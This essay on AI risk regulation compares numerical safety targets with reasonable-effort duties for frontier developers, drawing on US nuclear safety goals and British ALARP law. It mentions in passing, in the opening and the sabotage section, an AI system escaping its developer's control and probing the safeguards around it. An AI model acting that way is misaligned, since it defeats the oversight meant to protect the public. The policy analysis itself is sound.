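# Numerical safety targets or reasonable effort: what regulators should require of frontier AI developers

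## What is the choice between a numerical target and reasonable effort?

Governments can regulate the safety of dangerous technologies in two broad ways. They can set a numerical safety target, a maximum probability of a defined harm over a defined period. Or they can impose a reasonable-effort standard, a duty that a company meets by taking the right precautions, whatever risk remains. Both approaches have long histories. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that rules out continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). British safety law relies instead on a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). US nuclear regulation uses its numbers mostly to guide the regulator, although people often take it for the model of a numerical rule.

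The same choice now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The concern is catastrophic risk, the probability of an event that causes very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Terrorists might use a model to help build a biological weapon, criminals might use one to attack critical infrastructure, or a system might escape its developer's control.

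Industry leaders have publicly given high odds of an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also cites Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Yet no AI law in the United States or the European Union limits the probability of catastrophe that a developer may impose on the public. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

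That may change. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk-based safety framework. But the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that there was no consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final text, so the form of the duty is still undecided.

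### What a number has to specify

Koessler and colleagues follow international standards in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A rule can use a probability only if the harm, the period and the unit it applies to are specified. Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which is slightly more than 1% a year if spread evenly. Amodei's 25% can't be converted this way because it has no date, and "really, really badly" could mean extinction or something much less severe. Both estimates also concern the future of AI as a whole, so neither shows how much of the risk any one company adds.

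The total risk that a numerical limit permits depends on whether it applies to each model or to each company. Suppose a regulator limits the probability of catastrophe to one in 10,000 per year, and six developers run five models each. The number of units to which the limit applies separately, $N$, is 6 if it is set per company and 30 if it is set per model. If failures are independent, an annual limit of $p$ permits a $1-(1-p)^{NT}$ chance of at least one catastrophe over $T$ years.

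| The limit of 1 in 10,000 per year applies to | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| each of 30 models | 0.3% | 3% |
| each of 6 developers | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| all developers worldwide, together | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Every row uses the wording "one in 10,000", but the public's exposure differs by a factor of thirty across the rows. A limit per model also allows more total risk as companies release more models, and it invites argument over whether a new version counts as a new model. A worldwide limit avoids both problems, but somebody has to divide it among competitors in different countries.

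Older industries have natural units for measuring failure rates. At one failure per billion flight-hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would expect one such failure in a century. The equivalent unit for an AI model is much less clear, since many copies of a model may run at once and a single misuse might do all the damage.

A numerical target can limit either total risk or an increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. An increase has to be measured from a baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists comparisons with human performance, with an earlier state of the world, with the company's own previous model and with competitors'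 models. If every release is compared with the one before it, each increase can look small while total risk keeps rising.

### Severity is not probability

Much of the public argument confuses how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. According to a Politico report relayed by CNA, a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it poses a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These figures are severity thresholds, which set how large a harm must be for the law to apply. How likely the harm must be depends on the words "foreseeable" and "imminent", and the press account gives no number for either. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reads the clause as permission for a model to kill up to 50 people. Smaller harms would indeed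 fall outside this particular power, but that would not make them lawful.

Company policies have the same gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none of the companies states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

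The opposite error is to judge risk by severity alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk. Multiplying severity by probability then no longer helps anyone choose, because a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction rates as intolerable as one with a one-in-ten chance. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, recalls that the Manhattan Project's physicists feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and worked out whether it could before anyone tested a bomb. They treated the likelihood of the disaster as a separate question from its severity, and they had equations that bore directly on it. AI researchers have much less to work with.

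Regulators in other fields usually avoid the problem by setting several limits, with a lower permitted frequency for accidents that kill more people. This also keeps a rule from treating one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equivalent just because the expected number of deaths is the same.

### Four forms a rule can take

A *risk limit* is a numerical safety target that a company must meet before it may go ahead. For example, a regulator might bar a developer from releasing an AI model until the developer has shown that the chance of the model causing more than a thousand deaths in a year is below one in a million. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes such a rule, with thresholds set by the regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's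 risk and the government caps it. The cap lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a binding limit need not be strict.

A *safety goal* is a number the regulator aims for, and missing it does not by itself breach the rules. An AI regulator could adopt the same one-in-a-million figure, use it to decide which tests, security measures and monitoring to require, and then judge developers by whether they met those requirements. A limit could use the same number, but exceeding it would breach the rules. Koessler and colleagues similarly distinguish thresholds that determine a decision from thresholds that only inform it.

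A *reasonable-effort duty* requires a developer to take reasonable care to keep its models from causing mass deaths, without setting a numerical target. A regulator or court judges whether the developer took the precautions a careful company would take. Senate negotiators were drafting something close to this in September 2026. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also let the government block certain models it judges unsafe, so one statute can combine different forms of regulation.

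The remaining form is a *proxy*, where the rule measures something easier to observe than risk and attaches duties to it. The usual proxy is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. For instance, once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer must protect it against theft and block such requests before release. The EU's AI Act uses a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Computation is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Capability is a better one, but it mainly shows whether a harm is possible, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and leaves out much of what makes the harm likely, such as how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself.

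The forms lead to different results in hard cases. Suppose a developer has adopted every precaution known in the industry, and its best estimate still puts the annual risk at ten times the regulator's number. A risk limit would prohibit the release. Under a safety goal the release would be lawful, although the regulator would now have a reason to demand more of everyone. Under a reasonable-effort duty the developer has probably done what the law requires. Whether a capability threshold would affect the release can't be determined until someone tests what the model can do. The results are reversed for a careless developer with a weak model, which would meet the risk limit, if it could prove the figure, but fall short of reasonable care.

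The choice between a numerical target and reasonable effort is separate from the choice between precise and vague rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, to specific instructions, such as a prescribed testing protocol. A duty to make an effort can fall anywhere on that spectrum. A risk limit specifies the result exactly but leaves the developer to choose the means, which its supporters consider an advantage while safety methods are still changing.

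### Three questions that people run together

Deciding how safe is safe enough is a judgement about values, and engineers have no special authority to make it. It requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of precautions should count, and choosing how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. AI companies have mostly defined it for themselves.

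Two tools from other industries recur in the debate over how to show that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. Probabilistic risk assessment lists accident sequences, estimates the probability of each step and adds up the results. A safety case may include such a calculation, but it can also rest on arguments that produce no number. A legislature could adopt a target of one in a million, but current risk estimates for AI are too weak to show which models comply. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds in principle, call these estimates highly unreliable, and the computing professor Hussein Abbass, whom AFP quotes in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, calls the percentages in circulation "absolutely unscientific".

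Who bears the burden of proof is also a separate question from whether the rule contains a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have the state set the tolerable level of risk and the developer demonstrate that it has met it. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the government when it wants to halt a model, since the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to do so. British nuclear operators work under a reasonable-effort standard, but they must still show that further precautions would cost disproportionately more than they are worth.

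When evidence is poor, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the numerical target. *Taking control* (2023) proposes to prohibit AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer produces affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that AI experts do not know how to produce it. The proposal would therefore amount to a ban until they learn how. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, developers could release their systems because nobody could yet provide that proof.

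## How does US nuclear licensing use its numerical safety goals?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had numerical safety goals for reactors since 1986, but it does not license plants based on whether they meet those goals. The licence depends on whether the plant gives the public "adequate protection", a standard that Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 but did not define. In 1990, the NRC's commissioners reconsidered the role of the goals and concluded that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

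For their first two decades, US nuclear regulators had no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk, until the Reactor Safety Study provided one in 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, told Congress in 1956 that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making those accidents acceptably improbable, and containing any that still happened. Since its engineers could not estimate the probabilities, they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required plants to be able to cope with them. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Hossein Nourbakhsh's 2025 history for the NRC, notes that nobody directly addressed how safe was safe enough.

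### From two numbers to one

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 put pressure on the NRC to decide whether to set numerical safety goals. Within two months the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety matters for the NRC, recommended that the agency consider them. The committee sent the commissioners its own trial goals in October 1980.

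The proposal gave each risk an upper limit, above which it was unacceptable, and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the goal was fewer than 2. A large reactor generates a little less than 10 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. The committee was comparing nuclear power with coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same output, so the upper limit matched the lowest estimate for coal. For early deaths, which occur soon after an accident, the committee set the limit and goal one-fifth as high.

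The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent, an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as $1000^{1.2}$, or about 4,000. Plants that met the numbers would still have had to make improvements costing up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. The committee took this duty from radiation protection, where regulators call it "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Its proposal combined a risk limit, a safety goal and a reasonable-effort duty, much as British regulators do with ALARP.

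The Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade association, proposed numerical safety goals in 1981 but did not want risk calculations to become a licensing condition for individual plants. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that owners had strong financial reasons to prevent accidents, because an accident could destroy their investment. He accepted that the NRC would still have to require precautions such as remote siting and a containment building, which protect the public but not the plant. Frontier AI developers have a similar gap in their incentives, since a company loses a great deal if a rival steals its model but suffers only part of the harm if a terrorist uses the model to kill people.

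The proposal that the NRC published for comment in 1982 dropped the upper limits and gave each risk a single number. It kept ALARA, with operators comparing the cost of any further reduction in risk with its benefit, valued at $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people.) In 1983 the NRC revised the proposal, removing the ALARA wording from the goals and telling its staff to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the numerical objectives. A regulator who sets a numerical target for AI would also have to decide whether to require more of developers that meet it, because they can reasonably ask why they should do more.

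During a two-year trial of the 1983 version of the goals, the NRC barred parties from litigating them in licensing hearings and told its staff that compliance with existing regulations would remain the only basis for a licence. The staff then reviewed a few earlier regulatory decisions to see whether the goals would have changed them. According to the NRC history, the decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but that judgement depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. This is weak evidence that the goals would have guided decisions, since a different treatment of the uncertainties might have produced a different answer.

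### The 1986 goals and their arithmetic

The final policy statement of August 1986 contains two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of viable competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two quantitative health objectives measure whether plants meet these goals. For an average person living within one mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

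Converting these percentages into annual probabilities requires the background death rates. Taking accidents to kill about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year and cancer to kill about 2 in every 1,000, the objectives become:

$$\text{prompt death: } 0.001 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per year, or 1 in 2 million}$$

$$\text{fatal cancer: } 0.001 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year, or 1 in 500,000}$$

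The nuclear industry's 2019 guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, uses the same two values. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, other accidents would kill one of them every two years on average, and the values allow the plant to add one death every 2,000 years. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, about 200 of them would die of cancer from other causes each year, and the values allow the plant to add one cancer death every five years.

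The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that low. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, which left them free to accept a plant that missed the objective.

Both objectives concern the risk to an individual. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people are exposed. If ten times as many people lived around a plant, ten times as many could be expected to die, but whether the plant met the objective would not change. This matters only moderately for a reactor, because the danger is concentrated near the site, but it would matter much more for AI. An annual risk of 1 in 2 million for each of 340 million Americans could mean about 170 separate deaths a year, or a 1-in-2-million chance each year that everyone in the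 country dies at once. The individual risk is the same in both cases, so an objective of this kind does not distinguish between them.

### The benchmarks below the health objectives

To determine whether a plant meets the health objectives, analysts have to estimate how often the reactor core is damaged, how often radioactive material then escapes, where it travels and how many people it kills. This is laborious and each step adds uncertainty, so in 1987 the advisory committee proposed a hierarchy in which simpler measures substitute for the ones above them.

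| Level | What it measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative goals | Risk to individuals and society | None |
| Health objectives | Annual risk of death for people near the plant | 1 in 2 million (prompt), 1 in 500,000 (cancer) |
| Large release | Frequency of a major escape of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Core damage | Frequency of accidents that severely damage the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
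| Containment failure | Chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged | 1 in 10 |

Engineers use the core damage frequency more than any other number. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 100 reactors would average one core damage accident per century. Most of these accidents should harm nobody outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor, and the benchmark is that it fails in at most one in ten of them.

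The separate number for containment stops designers from relying on only one kind of protection. A plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 and no containment would release radioactive material as often as a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a containment that works nine times out of ten. A limit on releases alone would not distinguish between the two plants, but the one without containment would have no further protection if its engineers had underestimated the chance of core damage.

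Even this arrangement can discourage accident prevention. A designer might eliminate the accidents that containment handles easily, leaving fewer accidents overall but a larger share in which containment fails. The plant would be safer but look worse on the containment benchmark. The commissioners asked their staff to apply the benchmark in a way that would not discourage prevention.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 10 gives a release frequency of 1 in 100,000, ten times the guideline for a large release. The NRC published that guideline in 1986, before it had defined a large release.

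In 1989 the staff suggested defining a large release as one that could cause an early death outside the plant. The commissioners wanted a definition that did not depend on the site, and they believed the guideline was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. The staff tested candidate definitions at a representative site and found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent.

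A simple case shows why. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of the plant and a large release kills one of them. At one release per million reactor-years, the average resident's risk is

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10^{-9} \text{ per year,}$$

which is 500 times lower than the health objective of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A guideline intended as a shortcut would have imposed a new and much stricter policy without anyone having decided on it. The advisory committee agreed that the work should end, because a definition would either replace the existing goals or be redundant. The commissioners stopped it in June 1993. The NRC (1998) later considered deleting the guideline from the policy statement but never did so.

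In 1997 the staff proposed a substitute, the frequency of a large *early* release, meaning one before people nearby can evacuate. They used existing risk assessments to work out what frequency would meet the prompt-death objective, and set the benchmark at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Multiplying the core damage and containment numbers gives the same frequency. Anyone drafting a target for AI faces similar difficulties, because "catastrophe" is at least as hard to define as a large release and there is no comparable body of risk assessments from which to derive a benchmark.

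### What a licence depends on

In 1986 the commissioners limited the role of the goals in licensing decisions. They called the health objectives "aiming points or numerical benchmarks of performance". The goals did not replace the regulations, which every operator still had to follow. A comparison with the goals could be one factor in a licensing decision, but not the sole basis for it.

The commissioners explained their reasons more fully in a June 1990 memorandum, *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, signed by the agency's secretary, Chilk. The NRC had defined a level of risk it considered safe enough in order to improve public understanding of regulation and confidence in the plants. Its review of risk assessments for a sample of plants suggested that they did better than the health objectives required. The commissioners still refused to make the numbers into licensing standards because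 the uncertainties in the final results were too large. They doubted that a calculated pass was reliable enough to license a reactor on, and were not protecting plants that would have failed.

In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), William Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, proposed a revision of the policy that distinguished three types of uncertainty in risk analysis. These were parameter uncertainty (such as how often a valve fails), model uncertainty (such as whether the calculation represents human error correctly) and completeness uncertainty (the analysis may omit some risks). More data on valves reduces parameter uncertainty but does not account for types of failure missing from the model. At the commissioners' request, the draft also included the sentence "The safety goals are not limits, but goals". The commissioners then declined to issue the revision,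 and the 1986 statement remained unchanged as of the NRC's 2025 history.

In practice, a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the NRC's regulations, unless there is reason to think otherwise. In 1990 the commissioners described adequate protection as a finding they make case by case, for a particular plant on a particular site, and no probability defines the standard. If someone discovers an unforeseen hazard, or a known hazard turns out to be much more likely than expected, the NRC can demand more than its regulations require.

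The regulations require conservative design, which assumes that conditions will be worse and equipment weaker than engineers expect. They also require defence in depth, a series of protections designed so that the failure of one does not expose the public. Operators must prevent accidents, contain any that occur, and prepare for emergencies. The NRC also favours sites in less populated areas. Many of the resulting tests do not involve probability. In 1993, for example, the commissioners approved a goal that the containment of certain new designs should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. Engineers can check this by comparing the calculated stress on the structure with the stress it can bear.

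This makes US nuclear licensing mainly a system of required precautions, though far more detailed than a general duty of reasonable care. An operator must meet specific requirements that the NRC wrote after decades of research and experience with similar reactors, and it can't substitute an argument that it behaved sensibly. A reasonable-effort rule for AI could take the same form, but AI regulators have no comparable set of tested requirements to put in it.

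In 1989 the advisory committee proposed that the NRC use the goals to judge its own regulations rather than to decide individual licences. If plants built and operated under the regulations turned out, as a group, to be riskier than the goals allow, the NRC should consider the regulations inadequate and change them. An error in one plant's risk estimate would then matter less, because no single licence would depend on it. The weakness is that a plant can comply with every regulation and still be much riskier than the goals allow. It would not automatically lose its licence, and the public would depend on the NRC to notice the problem and act.

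### Where the numbers change decisions

The goals have the most influence when the NRC wants to impose a new requirement on plants that already have a licence. Under its backfit rule, an improvement beyond what adequate protection requires must substantially increase safety, and the increase must justify the cost. The staff use the core damage benchmark to decide what counts as substantial. According to the NRC history, a change that lowers the core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly does.

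If a new pump would reduce a plant's core damage frequency from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the reduction of 2 in 10,000 would be large enough for NRC staff to go on to compare costs and benefits. At a plant that already stands at 1 in 100,000, no improvement could achieve a reduction of that size, because the plant's entire core damage risk is smaller than that. The staff also consider how well the containment would perform, and smaller reductions may still qualify after further review. But this test generally protects the owners of safer plants from expensive demands, while helping the NRC justify improvements at riskier ones.

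The benchmarks also matter when an operator asks to change the terms on which the NRC licensed its plant. Under guidance the staff proposed in 1997, an operator whose plant has a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, or a large early release frequency above 1 in 100,000, should propose only changes that do not increase the relevant risk. Operators of plants below the benchmarks have more freedom. An error in the estimate is less dangerous here than in an original licensing decision, because the plant already complies with the regulations and the calculation concerns only the effect of a change.

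By 1990 the nuclear industry was aiming for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 in its new designs, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark. In June of that year the commissioners welcomed this ambition but refused to adopt the stricter number for advanced designs, saying that the agency should not turn industry objectives into new requirements. Their decision meant that companies did not have to fear a voluntary target would become law. That fear could lead a frontier AI developer to publish a weak target or none. But the decision also left the official benchmark at a level that the industry expected to beat comfortably.

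The distinction between a goal and a limit has become less sharp for the newest reactors. In 2020 the commissioners described their policy on applying the safety goals and related expectations as providing "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors", which sounds more like a limit than a goal. The industry's 2019 guidance goes further and states that the average individual risks "shall not exceed" the two health objectives. But the guidance's method is optional, and the NRC warned that its chart of permissible accident frequencies and radiation doses does not show regulatory limits. A company that uses the method has to compare its design with the numbers, but the NRC has still not made meeting them a general condition for operating a reactor.

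### Sabotage and other omissions

The goals do not cover sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. The commissioners excluded both in 1983 and again in 1986 because they saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". They promised to do everything needed to keep these risks very low, but they did not set a number for them. NRC security rules instead describe an attacking force that a plant must be able to defend against, which tests the plant's defences without requiring an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

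The risk of sabotage is hard to measure because attackers choose what to do. A pump's record at many plants is a fair guide to how often it will fail, but a saboteur looks for the weakest point, may disable several safety systems together and can change plans if guards protect one of them better. Past attacks are few and are a poor guide to what the next group will attempt. The advisory committee had already listed sabotage in 1980, along with earthquakes and multiple failures, among the reasons why nobody could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

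The exclusion of deliberate attacks severely limits what AI regulators can learn from nuclear regulation about setting a numerical target. The best-known numerical goals in nuclear safety cover equipment failure, human error and natural hazards. The NRC decided that it could not produce a number for deliberate attacks, the nuclear risk that most resembles AI misuse, and relied on required precautions instead. Terrorist and criminal misuse of frontier models is also deliberate, and a system that escaped its developer's control might search for weaknesses in the safeguards around it, as an attacker would.

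Estimates of the likelihood of an attack, based on intelligence reports and expert judgement, may help a government decide where to spend money. Even if analysts have become able to make such estimates since 1986, they would be much harder to defend in a licensing hearing, where the applicant has a strong incentive to present attackers as rare or incompetent.

The goals also leave out damage to land and property. An accident could contaminate a region and force everyone to leave, yet meet both health objectives if few people died. NRC staff acknowledged this in 1997, citing the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as evidence of how serious the loss of land could be. In 2000 they recommended against a separate numerical goal because their tools for estimating contamination far from a plant were too weak. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the staff offered the commissioners the option of a new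 policy on property damage, and most of the advisory committee favoured exploring such changes. The commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. AI bills that define severe harm partly in dollars would need a number for the kind of loss that the NRC left out.

The numbers also do not fully account for how well people run a plant. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a third performance objective, alongside core damage and containment, for the quality of operation. It could not say what the objective should be, and noted that existing methods mostly analysed a plant's design. In 1990 the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but said it could not be quantified in the same way, and asked the staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty. Two plants with the same design could therefore have similar calculated risks even if one was run much less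 carefully.

### The 2026 rule changes

Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026. Congress had told the NRC in 2019 to create a framework that would suit any type of reactor, because many existing rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water. Core damage frequency, for instance, makes little sense for a molten-salt reactor whose fuel is already liquid. The agency published its proposal in October 2024 and received 152 submissions containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026).

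Under Part 53, applicants propose their own measures of the plant's overall risk. An earlier staff draft would have turned the two health objectives from goals into legal requirements, but the commissioners removed them from the rule before publishing the 2024 proposal. Forty years after the policy statement, the commissioners again declined to make the objectives binding, even for new designs that their builders expect to be far safer than existing plants.

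If applicants choose the measure, each can use one that fits its design, but plants become harder to compare and applicants have an incentive to choose a measure that makes them look good. The NRC has to approve the application before the plant may operate, so it can reject a poor choice. Frontier developers also choose many of their own safety measures, but no US agency has to approve those choices before they release a model.

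The NRC's other 2026 proposal, made in July, would retire ALARA, a principle the commissioners had removed from the safety goals in 1983 but kept for everyday radiation protection. Nuclear operators must keep the doses that workers and the public receive below fixed limits, and ALARA requires them to reduce doses further where reasonable. The NRC also rejected a pure pass-or-fail dose limit, under which an operator would have no further duty once doses were below it.

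A duty to keep improving can lead to endless argument over whether the next precaution is worth its cost, but under a limit alone, a dose just below the line counts the same as no dose. Radiation doses are far easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, because workers can wear dosimeters that inspectors can read. Even so, the NRC did not want to rely on a limit alone. Despite its July proposal, ALARA remains binding on operators until a final rule replacing it takes effect.

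## How do British safety law and aviation combine numbers with effort?

In British safety law, the binding rule is a duty of effort, and regulators use numbers mainly to decide how strictly to apply it. Aviation regulators come closer to a true risk limit with their one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures, but they do not apply it to software errors, even though these can cause a crash.

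### The duty in Edwards

The leading case on ALARP, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), began when a widow sued Britain's state-owned coal company. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every passage miners travelled along. According to a note on the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), this duty was absolute unless the owner could prove that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The Court of Appeal had to decide what that phrase meant.

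Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" requires less than everything physically possible. The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

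This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a precaution costs £2 million and prevents harm worth £1 million, an economist would advise against it, but a British employer may still have to pay. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to employers generally and to risks they impose on the public. An employer facing prosecution still has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older cases continue to shape how lawyers understand the Act.

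The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, has published the guidance its inspectors use to apply the test. HSE has no formula for how large a disproportion must be, but says it should rise with the risk. Inspectors ignore whether a company can afford a precaution, so a start-up and a multinational running the same process owe the same protection. A company with several affordable options must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is almost as safe and much cheaper. HSE makes some allowance for older plants, because fitting a safeguard to an existing plant can cost far more than designing it into a new one.

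Inspectors rarely need a calculation, because they usually compare what a company does with "relevant good practice", such as an official code or an industry standard that HSE accepts. The people who wrote the standard have already weighed the risk against the cost, so a company that follows it does not normally have to weigh them again. HSE warns, though, that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good practice, so a company can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors do the same.

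A new hazard may have no established good practice, in which case the company has to assess the risk explicitly and justify its own precautions. A duty of effort therefore spares companies from estimating risk mainly where good practice already exists. This is a reason to doubt that such a duty would be easier to apply to frontier AI than a numerical target.

### Limits above and below the duty

Weighing risk against sacrifice does not by itself limit how high the risk can be. If every further precaution is extremely expensive, a company could satisfy ALARP and still expose people to a very high risk. HSE therefore places the duty between two numerical boundaries.

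The approach came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. It distinguished tolerable risks, which people take to gain some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling them and will reduce them further when possible, from acceptable risks, which people are content to leave as they are. HSE also wrote that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, not to experts alone.

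In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, the agency applied the framework to hazards in general.

| Region | Annual risk of death for an individual | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the risk comes down, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the upper and lower boundaries | The company reduces the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
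| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually no further action, although the legal duty remains |

The upper boundary is ten times stricter for the public because somebody else imposes the risk on them. HSE justifies the lower boundary on the grounds that one in a million is tiny compared with the risk from life's other dangers, which it puts at about a 1 in 100 chance of death per year, averaged over a lifetime.

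HSE describes these boundaries as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. So in most workplaces, the duty of effort, rather than the upper limit, determines which precautions a company must take.

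Like the American health objectives, these limits on individual risk do not distinguish many separate deaths from one mass accident. HSE therefore proposed a further limit for major industrial sites, under which the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. It based the figure on the risk from the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Anthropic's draft AI bill also has a 50-person threshold, but without a probability. HSE could set one because analysts had studied a real site and Parliament had then discussed its risk. HSE cautioned that the limit might not suit even a burst dam or a crowd crush.

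### An ordinary ALARP calculation

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Nobody nearby faces more than a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death from the explosion. That risk is in the tolerable region or below it, so the upper limit does not determine whether the plant must reduce it further.

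A safeguard that removed the risk entirely would avert, on average,

$$20 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 25 = 0.005 \text{ deaths.}$$

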